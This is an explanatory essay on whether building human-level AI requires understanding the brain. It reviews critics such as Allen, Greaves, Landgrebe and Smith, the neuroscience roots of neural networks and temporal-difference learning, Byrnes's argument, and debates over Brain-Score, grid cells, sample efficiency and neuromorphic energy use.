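According to AI Impacts' summary, Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or create something equivalent from scratch. They considered all three unlikely by 2045. Their conclusion fails if any one of the three succeeds, and creating something from scratch doesn't require neuroscience. They doubted this last route because AI research seemed far from the goal, was not improving exponentially, and would also run into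 the complexity brake.

In 2015 Loeb compared AI to space travel. Rockets kept improving, but astronomers discovered that the universe was far larger than anyone had thought. Similarly, engineers were close to fitting as many transistors on silicon as a brain has neurons, but neuroscientists kept finding that each neuron does more. The comparison suits emulation, where a discovery can add to what has to be copied, but not AI, because discoveries about neurons don't make a task such as proving a theorem any harder. Loeb partly accepted this. He expected networks of "1950s style neurons" to make whole professions obsolete even without further improvement, but he didn't think that would amount to human intelligence.

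Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further and argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* summarizes their argument as follows. Building such a machine requires emulating, in software, the kind of system that produces human-level intelligence. That system is complex and dynamic, and mathematics can't model such systems well enough. The first premise is the weak point, because chess programs beat grandmasters without emulating anything in a grandmaster's brain. It is unclear how many other abilities can be matched without emulation.

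AI can do a lot of difficult intellectual work without anyone understanding the brain. By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. None of these systems copies a brain, and neuroscientists still can't fully explain a worm's brain.

A defender of the critics can fairly reply that these systems may not match people at everything, and that 2045 is still almost two decades away, but would then have to name an ability that AI can't acquire without neuroscience and explain why. The brain's complexity alone doesn't explain it. The critics' other premise is unaffected, since a machine that proves theorems is no evidence that neuroscientists are close to understanding the brain. Language models do depend on brains, because they learn from text that people wrote, but their builders don't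 need to know how brains produce it.

### How little biology the borrowing took

Psychologists designed the first artificial neural networks as models of the mind, as Yovel and Abudarham point out in a reply to *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*, by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023). In 1958, one of these psychologists, Frank Rosenblatt, published the perceptron, an early network that learned to classify its inputs.

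At about the same time, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to an edge at one angle in one small part of the view, and others that respond to the same edge anywhere in a slightly larger area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers modeled on these two kinds of cell. Engineers later trained similar networks, called convolutional networks, by backpropagation, which works backwards from an error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. AlexNet, whose success in 2012 set off the current boom in AI, was a convolutional network.

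Engineers kept the idea of looking for the same small pattern all over an image because it requires far fewer weights. A 3-by-3-pixel filter has nine weights, however large the image is. Connecting every pixel of a 224-by-224 image to every unit in a layer of the same size would take 50,176², or about 2.5 billion.

In another reply to Bowers and colleagues, Moshe Gur cites Shimon Ullman's remark that the units in artificial neural networks omit almost everything known about biological neurons. Gur adds that these networks usually have more than 20 layers, while the visual pathway they supposedly imitate has four main areas. He also argues that much of the resemblance lies in shared words such as "layers" and "learning", and concludes that the networks can't be models of the visual cortex. For an engineer, the same facts show that a useful machine needs little biological detail.

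Later designs moved further from the brain. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) credit much of the recent progress to transformers, the networks behind today's language models, which suit the parallel processing of graphics chips.

Reward-prediction learning began with animal behaviour rather than neurons. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from surprise, changing their expectations in proportion to the gap between the reward they predicted and the one they got. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this into a method for machines, which calculates a prediction error at every step:

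δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V is the total reward the machine expects from a situation, r is the reward it has just received, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose V(now) is 0.5, no reward arrives, and the machine moves to a situation where V is 0.9. If γ is 1, the error δ is 0 + 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. A machine that corrects a tenth of each error would raise V(now) to 0.54.

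In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ, the prediction error in temporal-difference learning. The neurons fire when the monkey gets unexpected juice, and once it has learned that a signal predicts the juice, they fire at the signal instead. The algorithm came first and helped neuroscientists understand the cells.

### The three objections without a brain to match

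The measurement objection is much weaker against brain-inspired AI, because training supplies the values that a brain modeller would have to measure. Degeneracy means that many different sets of values give acceptable results. This prevents modellers from recovering a brain's real values, but it makes training easier because any of those sets will do.

Brain-inspired AI is also easier to test than an emulation, because researchers can measure how well it does a task without recordings from anyone's brain. In 2017, the last year of a contest to sort photographs into a thousand categories, 29 of 38 teams scored above 95%.

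A network can still pass a test for the wrong reason. Malhotra and colleagues added pixels to photographs that correlated with what each photograph showed. The networks learned to rely on the pixels and ignore the rest of the photograph, even when the only addition was a single pixel that people could hardly see. Summerfield and Thompson, who also replied to Bowers and colleagues, give a more natural example. If a network's training photographs show cows only in green fields, it will mistake any animal in a field for a cow. Values that the training data don't determine can therefore cause problems for engineers too once conditions change, but engineers can collect more photographs and retrain the network.

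The manageability objection still applies to anyone who wants to use the brain's own algorithms. Bowers and colleagues list some of what a theory of human vision has to explain. People fill in a large blind spot without noticing, combine glimpses from about three eye movements a second, hold only about four items in visual memory, and identify an object in roughly 150 milliseconds. An engineer who only wants a car to detect pedestrians does not need to account for these findings.

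### Byrnes's argument

In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes develops the distinction between building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and understanding the brain. By "brain-inspired" he means copying or reinventing the brain's high-level algorithms, not its spiking neurons.

Byrnes expects many of the brain's mechanisms to be practically impossible to explain. In 1996 Adrian Thompson reported using artificial evolution to design a circuit of 37 logic gates. It did a job that seemed impossible with so few parts, apparently with help from stray electrical effects, and it ran differently on supposedly identical chips. Byrnes thinks evolution has probably exploited similar side effects in neurons.

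A complicated mechanism may still do something simple. The circuit that drives a lobster's stomach muscles has puzzled researchers for decades, but its output is a rhythm, and Byrnes says he could program a rhythm in one line. He argues more generally that if a circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary code that does the same. The circuit must be exploiting some regularity in the animal's world, so people should be able to explain it in terms of that regularity.

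He is most confident about the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he thinks is a fairly uniform system for learning to predict events and choose rewarding actions. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he thinks instincts reside. An instinct might have helped our ancestors in 500 situations and harmed them in 499 others, and if so, there may be no simple description of what it computes.

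Byrnes even suggests that the principles of human intelligence will be easier to find than those of a 100-neuron worm. "Human intelligence" refers to a known set of abilities, while any detail of the worm might be an accident, or an adaptation to something that happens once in five generations. A commenter objected that he applied two standards, asking for algorithms in the human but molecular causes in the worm. This objection is largely right, because the worm is surely easier to understand if both are judged by the same standard.

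A more serious problem is that a rhythm is an unusually easy case. Von Neumann suspected that the simplest full account of how people see resemblances might be the wiring of the visual brain, and decades of hand-written programs never recognised cats as reliably as a child does. Trained networks do, using millions of weights that nobody can interpret. Byrnes's claim can still hold if people only need to understand how the cortex learns and can leave the skills themselves to training. But if the cortex runs hundreds of specialised learning algorithms rather than one throughout, finding them could take as long as working out the instincts.

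Byrnes admits that his forecast, that vague ideas about the neocortex might become AGI within a few decades, is a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". One of his examples is also out of date. He cited five-state "busy beaver" machines, which are very simple computer programs, because nobody could tell whether some of them would ever stop, but researchers settled the question in 2024. Some things that look inscrutable may therefore just need more work, although nobody can settle a question about a neural circuit without measuring it.

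### Whether networks that predict brain activity work like brains

Some neuroscientists hoped that AI would reveal the brain's algorithms as a by-product. Soon after AlexNet, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much like neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, an area important for this task. For several years, networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted these neurons' responses better. Brain-Score, a public leaderboard, now ranks networks by how well they predict neural recordings and behaviour.

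Bowers and colleagues reply that prediction doesn't show a shared mechanism, since a digital clock can predict a mechanical one perfectly. They describe an experiment by Marin Dujmović and colleagues on representational similarity analysis, a common way to compare a network with a brain. For each pair of images, researchers measure how differently the brain responds to the two, do the same for the network, and correlate the two sets of differences. Dujmović and colleagues trained a network on photographs in which a patch of pixels revealed the category. They placed the patches for two categories close together if a monkey's cortex responded similarly to those categories. The network's score then approached that of networks trained on ordinary photographs, even though it was relying on the patches.

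Bowers and colleagues also question how stable the scores are. One network scored 0.783 on one Brain-Score test of the primary visual cortex, placing it in the top 10, and 0.245 on another, placing it outside the top 110. The inferotemporal scores came from only three monkeys. Bowers and colleagues want controlled experiments instead, which change one feature of an image at a time. For example, people who see a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin call it a cat, while many networks classify it by its texture.

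James DiCarlo and other supporters of Brain-Score answered that the critics had offered no better model that can take a photograph as input. They had begun turning the critics' preferred experiments into Brain-Score tests, and on one of these, some networks already fell within the range of human variation. Summerfield and Thompson blamed the training task, because primates use vision to act rather than to label pictures, and have a second visual pathway that processes where things are. Bowers and colleagues responded that they had never proposed abandoning neural networks, and that a model that can't process photographs may still explain something about vision.

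DiCarlo and colleagues may be right that neural networks are the best models available, but that doesn't show that the networks share the brain's mechanisms. Error Statistics' *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) calls for severe tests, which a network with different mechanisms would probably fail. Adding controlled experiments to Brain-Score would meet much of this demand, as long as Brain-Score reports each result separately. Bowers and colleagues complain that it has previously obscured such results by averaging them.

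There has been a similar argument about *grid cells*, neurons in a region next to the hippocampus that fire whenever an animal reaches any point of an imaginary triangular lattice on the floor. Several teams reported that artificial networks developed grid cells when trained to track their position from their speed and direction. This suggested why brains have them.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks on this task in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square. Most learned to locate themselves to within 10 centimetres, but few developed anything like grid cells, even though a network needed only one grid-like unit to count as having them.

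Grids appeared reliably only when the researchers made the network report its position through output units whose response had a central peak surrounded by a ring of inhibition. The brain's place cells, which these units were supposed to represent, have no such ring. With a close variant of this response, only one of 1,086 runs produced equally clear grids, and two runs that differed from it only in their random starting values did not. The programmer's settings also determined the spacing of the grid. Real grid cells come in several groups whose spacings increase by a factor of about 1.4 from one group to the next, but almost every network had just one group.

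In *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. The question is still open. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of the theories, cites later work by Schaeffer and others in which a different kind of training produced several groups of grid cells.

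This dispute counts against one part of Byrnes's argument, because working out what a circuit is for has proved difficult even for one of the most studied cell types in the brain. It supports another part, because thousands of networks learned to navigate without grid cells, so an engineer who needs a machine to track its position doesn't have to settle the dispute.

Advances in AI have also stopped producing better models of the brain. Linsley and colleagues found that networks' predictions of inferotemporal neurons improved until the networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, when they explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate networks predicted the responses less well. In a second comparison, 111 networks matched human accuracy and four exceeded it, but one of those four, from 2023, predicted the neurons no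 better than a small network from 2019. Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021) had reported an early sign of this in *Brain hierarchy score*: among 29 networks, those that recognised images better tended to match the order of the brain's visual areas less well.

A network's score may not prove whether it works like a brain, but Linsley and colleagues have separate evidence of a difference. They asked people to mark the parts of each photograph that mattered for recognising the object, then checked which parts each network relied on. The most accurate networks increasingly relied on other features, such as backgrounds and even watermarks. Training networks to use the parts that people marked made them better at predicting neurons' activity. Brain-like vision is therefore possible in an artificial network, but engineers have to aim for it, and they can reach superhuman accuracy without it.

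Researchers are now designing tests that are harder for a model to pass by accident. Most scores measure only how well a model predicts neurons. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 units behave like neurons, while the other 900 respond to things the brain ignores. Those 100 could give the model a high score, even though the neurons couldn't predict the other 900. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) shows that training can substantially narrow the gap between how well a model predicts neurons and how well neurons predict the model, mainly by making the model easier to predict. The model's representations also became simpler, so the gap may have narrowed only because the model lost some of the features the brain ignores.

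*Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) tests whether a model reproduces the pattern of similarities across several brain regions, which can separate models that score alike on any one region. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) explains why such tests are necessary. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits matched on standard measures but differed in their internal circuits and in how well they coped with unfamiliar images. Tests also shouldn't require a model to match one brain more closely than another brain of the same species does, since two such brains respond differently to the same stimulus, as Aran Nayebi said on a podcast from The Transmitter (2025).

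### Learning from few examples, remembering and using little power

Today's AI still seems unlike a brain in how it learns and how much energy it uses. A teenager can learn to drive in about 30 hours, while self-driving cars need far more practice. *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay by Patel (2026), doubts that AI training has become much better at learning from few examples in recent years and attributes much of the apparent progress to broader and better data.

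*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* disputes the comparison, arguing that the teenager is only fine-tuning after about two decades of earlier training. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 117,000 hours, and 30 hours is less than 0.03% of it. But few of those hours involve anything like driving, and a modern AI system may also start with extensive general training. A fairer comparison would use a task where prior experience helps neither side much, such as a game with invented rules and meaningless symbols, and count how many examples each needs.

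Continual learning is difficult for artificial networks because new training can overwrite old skills. For example, a unit whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights at 0.5, correctly gives 1 when both inputs are 1. If it is then trained to give 0 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, training reduces w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged, so the unit now gives 0.5 on the first task. Weights of 0 and 1 would have solved both tasks, and training on a mixture of both tasks would have found them.

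Engineers often avoid the problem by mixing old examples with new ones or by freezing the part they want to keep. Bu and colleagues, for instance, trained a network to move a simulated arm, then froze it and trained only a second network that sent it instructions. These methods work, but a system that can't safely change its own weights doesn't learn from experience the way an animal does. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain also mixes old and new experiences, with the hippocampus storing events quickly and replaying them to a cortex that learns slowly. Engineers can use that principle without knowing the strengths of individual synapses.

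The brain runs on about 20 watts. Spiking, or "neuromorphic", chips are designed to approach its efficiency by keeping memory next to the circuits that use it and doing most of their computation only when an artificial neuron fires. Hala Point, which Intel announced in 2024 as the largest such system in the world, holds up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and uses at most 2,600 watts. Matching the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take about 75 of these systems and 195 kilowatts. Matching a quadrillion synapses would take about 7,800 systems and 20 megawatts, about a million times the brain's power.

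AI can be useful without matching the brain's energy efficiency. In a discussion below Byrnes's essay, a commenter argued that spiking hardware would eventually be essential, at least for robots that needed human-level intelligence in a brain-sized computer. Byrnes replied that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much energy as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a worker on his local minimum wage. That would be 200 kilowatts, or $20 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. He wasn't sure that even the robots would need spiking hardware. He suggested that evolution had only spiking neurons to work with, and that the algorithms behind human intelligence may not suit them particularly well.
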